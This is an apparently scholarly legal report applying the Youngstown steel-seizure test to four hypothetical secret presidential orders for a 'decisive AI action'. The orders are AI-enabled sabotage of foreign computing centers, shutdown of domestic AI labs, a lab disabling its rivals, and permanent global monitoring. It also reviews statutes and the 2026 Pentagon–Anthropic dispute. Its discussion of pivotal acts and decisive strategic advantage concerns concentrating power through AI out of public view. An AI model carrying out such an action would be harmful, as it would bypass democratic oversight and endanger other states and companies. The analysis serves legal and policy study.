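# Could a president alone authorize a secret, decisive AI action? The Youngstown test applied

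## The steel seizure case and the AI actions in question

The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and raise money, and it gives the president the power to carry out those laws and command the armed forces. Presidents sometimes act without waiting for Congress, and when someone challenges them, lawyers and judges usually turn to a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel seizure case. The Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman had no power to take over the country's steel mills. The test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with that ruling and sorted presidential acts into three categories, according to whether Congress had authorized them, said nothing about them, or opposed them.

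The same test is the natural starting point for a harder, still hypothetical case, in which a president secretly approves the use of advanced artificial intelligence to change the world's balance of power in a single action, and Congress never decides on the matter in public. No court has ruled on anything like this, so any answer, even a confident one from a government lawyer or company counsel, is an argument from older cases and from statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Legality is also a narrower question than legitimacy, the moral standing of a decision in the eyes of the people it binds, and a president's decision could have one without the other.

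### The seizure and the lawsuit

In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the large steel companies and the steelworkers' union could not agree on a new contract. On December 18 the union gave notice that it would strike when the old contract ran out at the end of the month. After federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, Truman referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, part of his administration's effort to hold down inflation, and the union postponed its strike. In March 1952 the board recommended raises averaging 13¼ cents an hour. The union accepted this as a basis for settlement, but the companies refused to settle without a large increase in steel prices. On April 4 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

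Truman signed Executive Order 10340 on April 8, a few hours before the deadline. He directed his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer issued his own orders the same day, appointing each company's president to manage its plants for the government. Truman based the seizure on the whole of his powers as president and commander in chief rather than on any particular statute.

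Truman did all this openly. At 10:30 that night he announced the seizure in a broadcast from the White House. He said the country had no stockpile of the steel it needed for defense, and that a shutdown would halt the making of shells and bombs for Korea and delay the atomic energy program (Truman Library, 1952). The next morning he sent Congress a message listing other courses it might prefer, including letting the mills close, and called the choice "a matter for the Congress to determine" (Truman Library, 1952). On April 21 he wrote to the Senate, which was considering a ban on spending money to operate the mills. He conceded that Congress could reject what he had done, but thought it should then supply a plan of its own (Truman Library, 1952). The only evidence for the seizure that he withheld was military information "that would be of value to the enemy."

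The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. One federal judge refused them a temporary restraining order, but another, David Pine, ruled for them in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). His opinion was dated April 29, and his injunction, a court order that barred Sawyer from continuing the seizure, followed on April 30. The government had argued that the president had a "broad residuum of power" to meet emergencies and that no court could review his finding that an emergency existed. Pine found no such power in Article II, the part of the Constitution that deals with the presidency. Earlier presidents had seized property without a statute, but in his view repeating an unlawful act did not make the next one lawful. He considered a strike "with all its awful results" less harmful to the public than a ruling that conceded unlimited executive power.

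The court of appeals suspended the injunction the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and upheld Pine on June 2 by six votes to three, with Chief Justice Fred Vinson writing for the dissenters. Truman returned the mills at once. On June 10 he addressed a joint session of Congress. The Senate soon rejected a proposal along the lines he had recommended, by 47 votes to 32, according to the archive's note to *President Truman's Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (Truman, 1952).

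The final ruling came 55 days after the order. The courts could act that quickly, and with some effect, because of facts that had little to do with constitutional doctrine. The order was public, a named official was carrying it out, the owners knew what they had lost, and the mills were intact and could be returned to them. In a secret AI operation, all of these conditions might be absent.

### Why later courts follow Jackson rather than Black

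Justice Hugo Black wrote in the opinion of the Court that the president's power to issue an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." He found no statute that authorized the seizure. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947, while debating the Taft-Hartley Act on labor relations, Congress had also voted down an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor emergencies. Black found no authority in the Constitution either. He thought that commanding an army did not include taking private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, and that a president who takes property to serve a policy of his own is making law, which is Congress's job. Black treated the line between making law and executing it as fixed, with every order on one side or the other.

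Jackson joined Black's opinion but thought the line was less steady. He had served as Solicitor General and Attorney General under Franklin Roosevelt and had given presidents this kind of advice. In his concurrence (an opinion by a judge who agrees with the result but wants to add to or change the reasons), he wrote that presidential powers are "not fixed" and fluctuate with Congress's position. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in another concurrence, also took a more flexible view than Black.

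When Jackson's opinion appeared, scholars praised it but few others took notice, according to Bunk's *Reintroducing Justice Robert Jackson*. Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted it in 1974, when the Court ruled against President Nixon's claim that he could withhold the White House tapes. Louis Fisher's *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power* reports that courts came to cite the concurrence more often than any other decision on the scope of presidential power. It gives the example of *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Court used Jackson's three categories to decide a dispute over recognizing foreign sovereigns. John Roberts told the Senate at his 2005 confirmation hearing that Jackson's approach was the appropriate one. As Chief Justice, he referred to *Youngstown* a dozen times in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution,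 and most of those references were to Jackson. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), which counts these references, credits the concurrence's staying power to Jackson's government experience, his eloquence and the force of his reasoning.

A more practical reason probably matters as much. On most contested subjects the president and Congress both hold some power, and when each can point to a clause of the Constitution, Black's rule gives a judge little help, while Jackson's categories give some. But the 2026 essay points out that the Court in *Trump v. United States* cited Black's rule with approval, so a president must still trace an order to a statute or to the Constitution before the strength of the claim matters.

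### The three categories

Jackson introduced his scheme as "a somewhat over-simplified grouping of practical situations." Its wording matters because later disputes depend on single phrases. The text below is from FindLaw.

In category one, the president acts "pursuant to an express or implied authorization of Congress." His authority is then at its maximum because it combines his own powers with "all that Congress can delegate." If a court strikes down such an act, that usually means the federal government as a whole lacks the power. Jackson added that if Congress had authorized the steel seizure, judges would have given it the strongest of presumptions, and any challenger would have carried a heavy burden of persuasion.

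Category two covers a president who acts "in absence of either a congressional grant or denial of authority." He can then rely only on his independent powers, those the Constitution gives him without any statute. Jackson added that there is "a zone of twilight" in which the president and Congress may both have authority, or in which it is unclear how the Constitution divides it. Inertia or indifference in Congress may sometimes, at least in practice, allow the president to act. He wrote that the outcome of a real test was likely to depend on "the imperatives of events and contemporary imponderables" more than on theory.

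Jackson's third category covers measures "incompatible with the expressed or implied will of Congress." The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb," because he can rely only on "his own constitutional powers minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the ..." A court can uphold the president only by holding that Congress may not act on the subject at all. Jackson called such a power "conclusive and preclusive," and lawyers also call it exclusive.

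The president has his own powers plus those of Congress in category one, his own powers alone in category two, and his own powers minus those of Congress in category three. The subtraction applies subject by subject. Congress can authorize the taking of private property and regulate labor disputes, so a president who seizes a factory against Congress's will cannot rely on any authority he shares with it over those subjects. He needs a power that Congress could not have limited by statute, and Truman had none.

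Jackson ruled out category one because the government conceded that Congress had not authorized the seizure. He ruled out category two because Congress had not left the field open. It had provided one procedure for seizing plants that refused compulsory government orders, another for condemning property the government needed, and a third, in the Taft-Hartley Act, for strikes that threatened the wider economy. Truman had used none of them. No statute expressly prohibited him from seizing a steel mill in a labor dispute, but Jackson inferred the will of Congress from the procedures it had chosen and placed the order in category three. Lawyers arguing over a secret AI order would also dispute what Congress had implied, because category one includes actions with its implied authorization and category three includes actions against its implied will.

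Scholars disagree about how much Jackson's scheme can settle. Rosen (2007), in *Revisiting Youngstown*, reported that virtually all legal analysts accept it as the right framework for contests between Congress and the commander in chief, but argued that it does not resolve them. Fisher makes the more modest complaint that Jackson's categories, though a starting point, are general enough that competent people will put the same act in different ones. In 2024, Roberts used Jackson's phrase "conclusive and preclusive" to describe presidential powers that Congress cannot regulate and courts cannot examine. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* objects that he left out Jackson's main point, that judges should treat any claim to such a power "with caution." The essay is right about the text, since Jackson was describing the claim a president is driven to make when every easier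 one has failed.

### What counts as a decisive AI action

A decisive AI action is a single use of advanced AI that changes the world's balance of power in a way others cannot easily reverse. The term draws on two ideas from the literature on AI. The first is the "pivotal act," which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, described in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that whoever first controls a powerful and safe system would need to use it for some large task that stops everyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI models. He used the example to show how much power such a task would require and did not recommend it as a plan.

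A president's sincere belief that a pivotal act would save the country would not determine whether ordering it was legal. A pivotal act is protective by definition, but Truman also believed that he was protecting soldiers in the field when he seized the steel mills. Jackson opened his concurrence by warning that judges and officials tend to confuse the validity of a power with "the cause it is invoked to promote."

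The other idea is the decisive strategic advantage, a term Patell and Guest (2026) use in *Demonstrating Restraint* for a state's ability to "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to hold that position indefinitely. They write that sole possession of very powerful AI might bring the United States closer to this advantage through means such as new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and finely designed influence operations abroad.

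Patell and Guest also doubt that a state could gain such an advantage. They write that the capabilities are speculative, and that a state with the advantage would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to something short of disaster. Against a nuclear power, many demanding technical conditions would have to be met at the same time. Patell and Guest take their definition from another scholar, Coates, who thinks that even sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give a state the advantage.

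These doubts apply less to a decisive AI action than to a decisive strategic advantage, because the action does not have to be total or permanent. Knocking out a rival's computing centers for several years could shift the balance of power even if the rival kept its missiles. The legal question also remains, because counsel has to judge an order when it arrives, before anyone knows whether the operation will work, and a failed attempt may still do great damage. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might go to war, even at the risk of nuclear escalation, to prevent an American advantage they believe is coming, whether or not it is technically possible. Congress therefore has a stake in such an order even if the president's advisers have overestimated what their system can do.

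### Three forms of secret sanction

Secret sanction is a president's unannounced approval of a decisive AI action. It can take more than one form, and the form affects who carries out the action, what record exists and whom anyone could sue.

The president could order a cabinet secretary, a general or the head of an agency to act, and people on the public payroll would do the work. This is the form closest to Truman's 1952 seizure. His order left records that the steel companies could take to court: a signed text, Sawyer's orders under it, and telegrams to the company presidents. A secret order can leave much the same records, but in classified files, where the people with a reason to object will not see them.

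A president could permit a private company to carry out the action. The president would tell a laboratory that it may go ahead, perhaps in a signed memorandum, in a conversation, or by promising that nobody will prosecute. This route is tempting because companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI in the United States, as Patell and Guest observe. The government has begun to buy from them, and Patell and Guest cite military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

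Truman also relied on private managers, but the steel executives ran their mills for the United States under Sawyer's supervision. A laboratory that acts with the president's permission acts for itself, and the president's word may be its only connection to the government. Foreign governments may ignore this distinction. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

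Knowing inaction is harder to classify. The president learns that a company is about to carry out a decisive AI action, could stop it, and lets it happen. There may be no document. Jackson's definitions all describe a president who "acts" or "takes measures," so they fit this conduct awkwardly. Yet the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed," and breaking into other people's computers is ordinarily a crime. Inaction can also be hard to distinguish from permission. If a president hears the plan at a briefing, nods and moves on to the next item, the company's lawyers and the White House may later describe that response very differently.

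### Four test actions

This report applies the Youngstown test to four hypothetical operations. In each one, the AI system works as its operators intend, and Congress has held no public vote on the operation.

In action A, the president signs a secret order for the military to disable a foreign state's AI computing centers. An AI system finds flaws in the software that controls the centers' power and cooling, and military operators use those flaws to wreck equipment that will take years to replace. The two countries are not at war. No American soldier crosses the border, and the government intends to hide its role permanently.

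In action B, officials shut down private AI computing centers inside the United States because the president has concluded that their owners are close to building a system nobody can control. The owners have broken no law. Officials arrive with a secret order, disconnect the machines and tell the owners to say nothing. If the centers hold enough of the world's computing power, the shutdown changes the balance between states as well as between companies. Like the steel companies, the owners know what has happened to them and who did it. However, Truman took the mills to keep them producing, while the officials in action B intervene to stop production.

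In action C, a private laboratory uses its own AI system to disable the systems of its rivals, some of them American companies and some abroad, and becomes the only developer of the most advanced models. Its executives hold a secret presidential memorandum saying that the operation serves national security and may proceed. No government official takes part. The rivals see their systems fail but have no way of knowing about the memorandum. In a variant, the president learns of the plan in advance but neither authorizes it nor intervenes.

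In action D, a government AI system permanently monitors all large computing facilities in the world for any attempt to build a competing system. It inspects data stored in or passing through them, and some of that data belongs to Americans, at facilities both in the United States and abroad. The president gives the order once, in secret, but the monitoring continues under later presidents and needs money every year. The monitoring damages nothing, so the facilities' owners and the people whose data it reads may never have an occasion to complain.

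## Step one: has Congress authorized the action?

No federal statute mentions a decisive AI action. To place one of the four test actions in category one, a lawyer has to find authority in laws Congress wrote for other purposes, such as wartime production, economic sanctions, communications lines, armed force and military hacking. Congress has also passed a statute on covert action and approves some spending in secret, but these bear mainly on what Congress knew.

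Counsel first reads the order to identify who would do what, to whose property, and in which country. One order can contain several acts, and authority for one does not extend to the others. Action D, for example, combines separate acts: making an American cloud company install a monitoring tool, reading its customers' data, and breaking into a computing center abroad. For each act, counsel needs to know what a statute permits, what must happen before the president may use it, and what limits it sets.

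Jackson's category one includes implied as well as express authorization, so Congress may have authorized the action even if no statute says so explicitly. It is harder to predict how much authority a court will infer. The Supreme Court's latest guidance comes from a case about tariffs.

### How clear the statute has to be

In 2025 President Donald Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that authorizes economic measures against foreign threats. Most imports faced a duty of at least 10 percent, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

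The government had conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the question was whether the statute granted that power, in particular through the words "regulate" and "importation." Chief Justice Roberts, in the part of his opinion that five colleagues joined, found no power to tax in those words. None of the eight other verbs listed with "regulate" lets the president raise revenue, and when Congress delegates tariff powers in other laws, it does so expressly and with limits. The government also argued that a president who may prohibit imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers on the list.

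Roberts and two of those colleagues, Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that a claim to extraordinary delegated power needs clear authorization from Congress. The Court had already used this kind of reasoning to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. The government asked for exceptions for emergency statutes and for foreign affairs, and the three justices refused both.

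Roberts quoted Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest declared during the Iranian hostage crisis, and that Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end one. He was more guarded about foreign affairs, accepting that the president has some independent powers there and that Congress may want to give him flexibility. But the Constitution gives peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, and Roberts saw no reason to presume that Congress would give up that power through vague language. He qualified this conclusion with the phrase "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs."

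Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), she thought the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation were enough, because "regulate" does not mean "tax" in common speech or in Congress's usage. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the committee reports behind IEEPA showed that Congress intended to let presidents freeze and control transactions in foreign property.

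Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports. He thought Congress would have known, when it passed IEEPA in 1977, that one federal court had read the same words in an earlier statute to allow some tariffs. He therefore found the authorization clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply in this way to foreign affairs.

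Only the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined are binding. They cover the facts, Congress's power to tax and the reading of IEEPA's text. Only three justices supported the passage rejecting the two exceptions, but the rejection of an emergency exception has further support because the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student debt case, *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). No majority in *Learning Resources* decided whether the doctrine applies to statutes on foreign affairs or national security. Three justices applied it to such a statute, three wanted an exception, and three found it unnecessary to decide.

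Both sides can therefore use the case to argue about a secret AI order. A challenger will say that a decisive AI action raises the same suspicions Roberts had, because the stakes are enormous, there is no precedent, and nobody had read the statute that way before. The president's lawyers will answer that Roberts relied on Congress's sole control of tariffs, whereas the president has some constitutional power of his own over military operations abroad. That answer is reasonable for action A, in which the military disables a foreign state's computing centers. It is weak for action B, in which officials shut down private American centers, because the government would be interfering with private property and domestic commerce, as it did in 1952. Even a judge who leaves the doctrine aside may rule against the president, as Kagan did.

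The most useful precedent for a looser reading is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. The Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorize suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran, but it upheld the suspension, partly because it saw the statute as a sign that Congress accepted "a broad scope for executive action." The majority in *Learning Resources* described that decision as "exceedingly narrow." A government lawyer can still cite it, but it would be weak support for an action of this size.

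### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 was already in force when Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War. It then authorized the president to requisition and condemn property, which was one of the procedures Jackson said Truman could have used. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so the Act gives a president who wants to take over a computing center today less authority than it gave Truman.

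The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what remains of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions, a power to gather information and provisions for voluntary agreements with industry.

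The main condition for using Title I is loose, since the president only has to consider its use "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The Congressional Research Service says he must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption of the civilian market. The statute attaches those two findings to a narrower use, controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so a secret order to one laboratory might not need them.

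If enacted, H.R. 7688 would narrow the president's current authority by limiting the priority power to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but as of August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

The Act's powers are meant to get things made and delivered. For action B, the government's best argument would rest on the word "allocate." It would argue that computing centers are facilities and their chips are materials, so a president who may allocate both could decide that a dangerous project should receive none. The owners would reply that allocating something means dividing it among users, which an order to switch machines off does not do. *Learning Resources* supports the owners, since the Court refused to treat one kind of power as a milder version of another. The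 owners would also ask why Congress once thought it needed a separate power to requisition a plant if Title I already allowed the government to close one.

Title III could fund the chips and power that a decisive AI action needs, but it does not authorize using the finished system against anyone.

Counsel must also check the date, because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress let the September 30, 2025 expiry date pass and did not extend the Act until November (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The defense authorization act of December 2025 then moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

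Congress then extended the Defense Production Act from September 30 to December 11, 2026, through section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill (*Congressional Record*, 2026). The president signed the bill on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In October the administration announced plans to use the Act to support gas and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

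In early December, the next extension was still unsettled. According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the White House budget office had sent Congress its requests for another stopgap, lasting until March 31. Congress could include an extension of the Act in that bill. Without a later statute, an order could not rely on Title I after December 11. Four sections of the Act do not expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies that comply with orders later found invalid, but none of the four grants the power to compel priority performance.

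### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing Title I on an AI company. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had a military contract that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

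Rozenshtein's main point in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) was that the lawfulness of the threat depended on what the government would demand. He considered two possible demands, which are excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*. The Pentagon might want Claude as it stood, without the limits in the contract, or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions built into the model. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted the contract limits gone, and that each side's reading of the statute would follow from how it described this demand.

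The government could describe it as an order for a product that Anthropic already makes and sells to the military. Title I exists to prevent suppliers from refusing such orders. On this reading, a limit on use is a commercial term, like a delivery date, and a company cannot refuse a priority order because of it.

Anthropic could answer that Title I governs whose order a company fills first but leaves the company to decide what it sells. Claude without use limits would then be a service Anthropic does not offer. The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders give this argument some support, because they let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. The government would reply that the executive branch wrote these regulations and can change them.

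Retraining would be harder to justify, because a power to prioritize orders does not obviously include a power to make Anthropic build something it had decided not to build. The government could point out that Title I covers services as well as goods, and that military suppliers often adapt their products, but those suppliers usually agree to do so. The law firm Jones Walker described the threat as an attempt to make a private company "redesign the safety architecture of its product." If that was the demand, Anthropic had a much stronger argument than the government.

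Earlier practice helps each side a little. President Joe Biden used the Act to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, so it is difficult to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI. However, he relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII, and Rozenshtein considered a move to Title I "an enormous escalation." Biden's order shows that a company may have to tell the government about its model, but it does not settle whether the company must change the model.

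Members of Congress also disputed the threat. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize resources for national security, not to let officials "extort American companies," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A court would give little weight to one senator's opinion of what Congress meant in 1950. Her statement does show that some members would oppose a broad reading if they knew about it, but they wouldn't know if the order were secret.

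No court ruled on the question. The administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Jones Walker identifies his authority as 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement statute. Business Today (2026) reported that Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. The government needs far less authority to refuse to buy from a company than to compel it to sell.

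A secret order could raise the same problem more acutely. For action A, a president might demand access to a laboratory's existing model, a version retrained to carry out attacks, or the company's engineers to run the operation. The case under Title I is weaker for each successive demand. Even a valid order for the system would not authorize the attack, just as a valid priority order for a warship's steel does not authorize anyone to fire its guns. Title I gives no support to action C, in which a laboratory attacks its rivals on its own behalf.

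### Sanctions powers under IEEPA

IEEPA names more kinds of action than the Defense Production Act does. Among other things, the president may block, regulate, nullify, prevent or prohibit the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest." He may act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise."

To use IEEPA's powers, the president must identify an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States and declare a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act requires him to send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, and IEEPA requires him to report to Congress when he uses the powers. He could classify operational details, but he could not lawfully keep the emergency secret. IEEPA is therefore a poor fit for an operation that depends on nobody knowing the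 president has acted.

In action B, the Act does not cover a center that belongs entirely to Americans and serves only Americans. Many large centers have foreign investors, lenders or customers, and the government would argue that any of these gives a foreign national an interest in the property. It could then prohibit the use of the machines until the emergency ended. The government would still need to show that the threat comes substantially from abroad. If the president fears that an American company is about to build a system nobody can control, that threat is mainly domestic. He could try to recast it as a danger that foreign agents will steal the system, if the facts allow.

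The wording can just barely be read to cover action A, on the argument that wrecking a foreign state's machines "prevents" the "use" of property in which a foreign country has an interest, and that "or otherwise" covers the method. But the powers apply to people and property under American jurisdiction, and the machines in action A are in another country. The six-justice part of *Learning Resources* is a further obstacle because it described the verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic ones engaged in foreign commerce, and sabotage is neither.

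The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could authorize some preparation for a decisive AI action, such as freezing a rival state's American assets or cutting off its purchases of American computing services. The sabotage itself would need another source of authority.

### The communications statute

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now 47 U.S.C. 606, is the closest match to action B. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he may close any facility for wire communication in the country, remove its equipment or put it under the control of a government department. Congress added this power in early 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The owners are entitled to just compensation. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat is over, and Congress can end it sooner. A separate provision on radio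 stations also applies in other national emergencies, but it does not cover computing centers.

The parties would dispute whether an AI computing center is a facility for wire communication. The Act defines wire communication broadly, to include the apparatus and services "incidental to" sending signals by wire or cable. The government would argue that a modern center consists of thousands of machines exchanging signals over cable, and that it is useless without its connection to the outside world. It could add that Congress wrote the statute in terms of what the president "deems necessary." In *Learning Resources*, the Court cited similar language in another trade law as one reason for reading that law more generously than IEEPA.

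The owners would answer that the statute covers equipment that exists to send signals, while their equipment sends signals in order to compute. If a cable connection were enough, the president could close nearly every office, hospital and factory in the country, and it is hard to believe that Congress intended this in 1942. A court that applies the major questions doctrine would probably agree with the owners, and a court that reads the text in the ordinary way might too.

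The government would have a stronger case for a narrower order that closed only the communications lines serving the center, because the statute covers those lines more plainly than it covers the processors. Such an order might interrupt a training run spread across several sites, but it would not necessarily stop one inside a single building.

Either version requires the president to proclaim that there is a war or a threat of war. He could not honestly do so only because he was worried about an American laboratory's software. He might if another state's progress made war a real prospect, but the proclamation would alert Congress, the owners and that state. Section 706 also applies only within American jurisdiction, so it cannot authorize action A or the foreign part of action D.

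### Armed force and military cyber operations

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force", but only against those responsible and those who harbored them. The president determines which nations, organizations or persons were involved, and successive administrations have extended the authorization to groups they regard as associated with al-Qaeda. Even a generous reading would not cover a foreign state's AI program with no connection to those attacks. Congress repealed the separate 1991 and 2002 Iraq authorizations in the defense act of December 2025.

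If Congress authorized force against the state in action A, the president would not need a separate statute for each weapon. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a majority of the justices accepted that the 2001 authorization allowed the military to detain enemy fighters, although it does not mention detention. The controlling opinion treated capture as a basic part of waging war, and disabling an enemy's computers would probably qualify too. But this reasoning covers the means of fighting an enemy only after Congress has authorized force against that enemy, which it has not done in action A.

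The statute on military cyber operations, 10 U.S.C. 394, is the most promising one for action A. Congress rewrote and expanded it in 2018 after years of uncertainty about what the military could do online in peacetime. Unlike IEEPA and section 706, it covers clandestine operations, which the Secretary of Defense may conduct along with other cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies. Congress also affirmed that these operations may take place "short of hostilities" and in places where there is no fighting.

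The president's lawyers would argue that this covers nearly everything in action A. The military would carry out a clandestine operation through computer networks, without sending soldiers across a border, to defend the country against a rival's AI. Congress knew that such operations happen in secret and approved of them.

However, the Secretary may conduct these operations only "when appropriately authorized," and the section does not specify who gives the authorization or what it may cover. The government would answer that the president gives it, and the statute's definition of a clandestine operation does mention authorization by the president or the Secretary. But under the section's rule of construction, nothing in it authorizes specific military operations. The section is best read as confirming that the military may work in this field, while leaving the authority for any particular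 attack to come from elsewhere.

The purposes Congress mentioned include preparing for possible conflict, protecting forces and deterring hostilities. Destroying equipment that another state will need years to replace is a much larger operation, and the victim may regard it as an act of war. If it amounts to hostilities, it falls outside the language the president would be relying on. "Hostilities" is a term from the War Powers Resolution, and administrations have read it narrowly.

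Section 1642 of the same 2018 law shows how Congress words an authorization for cyber operations against particular states. It names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, and allows proportionate action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt and deter an active, systematic and continuing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States. If one of the four were conducting such a campaign, the president would have category one authority to respond to it. But he would struggle to justify crippling that state's whole AI industry as proportionate, and building a powerful model is not a cyberattack. In *Learning Resources*, clear and limited tariff laws similarly counted against finding a tariff power in a statute that did not mention one.

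Section 394 therefore moves action A closer to category one than any other statute does. A lawyer could fairly claim implied authorization for a limited operation against a system that was being used to attack the United States. The claim is much weaker for a strike meant to change the balance of power permanently.

Congress could remove some of this doubt in its annual defense authorization act, where it enacted both provisions. The latest act in force, for fiscal year 2026, directed the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than today's. An instruction to study such systems does not authorize using them against another state. The next act was unfinished in early December, so counsel would need to read the final text. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the House passed its version in July, the full Senate had not passed one by late October,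 and AI was among the subjects still to be negotiated.

### Orders, memoranda and the White House accord

A president's own earlier orders and memoranda, whether public or classified, cannot substitute for a statute. They can only direct officials in using powers the president already has, so Truman's executive order could not make the steel seizure lawful.

The recent orders on AI show the difference between directing federal agencies and binding private companies. Biden's reporting rules for AI developers had legal force because he relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, and that statute remained after his order was rescinded. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 could tell Pentagon officials which contract terms to seek, but it could not oblige Anthropic to accept them, so he turned to a statute in February. Trump's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products concerned what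 federal agencies buy and use.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A statute must pass both houses of Congress and go to the president for signature or veto. The accord passed neither house, so it delegates no power to the president.

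If a laboratory contracts to let the government use its system, the government does not need to compel it under the Defense Production Act. But the laboratory can consent only for itself. In action C, its rivals have not agreed, and an attack on their systems would need authority from Congress, which neither the accord nor the president's secret memorandum supplies.

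## Step two: has Congress forbidden it?

An order that no statute authorizes may still be lawful if the president has enough power of his own. If Congress has forbidden the order, it falls into category three and is much harder to defend. Counsel who found little support in step one therefore has to search the statutes again, this time for prohibitions.

Some express prohibitions are criminal laws that apply to "whoever" does a certain thing, including soldiers and company engineers. Others allow an action only through one procedure or only for a limited time. Counsel checks whom each prohibition covers, whether it applies abroad and what exceptions it has. An implied prohibition takes more work, because counsel has to infer Congress's intent from its actions.

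### Inferring a prohibition

Justice Frankfurter gave the fullest account in *Youngstown* of how Congress had forbidden the steel seizure without saying so in a statute. He counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had let the executive take over production, transport, communications or storage facilities, always with limits and safeguards. He also relied on Congress's refusal to grant a seizure power in 1947, after a winter of telephone and coal strikes. The House had voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have granted it. Frankfurter concluded that Congress had withheld the power "as though it had said so in so many words."

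Jackson relied more on the procedures Congress had enacted, which Truman had ignored. A lawyer can therefore look for a power that Congress considered and refused to grant, or for a procedure that the president is trying to avoid. A refusal counts most when Congress understood the proposal and voted on it, but most bills die without a vote. Patell and Guest list three bills, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, that would have revised or replaced the main war powers statute. Congress enacted none of them, and their failure neither forbids nor permits presidential action.

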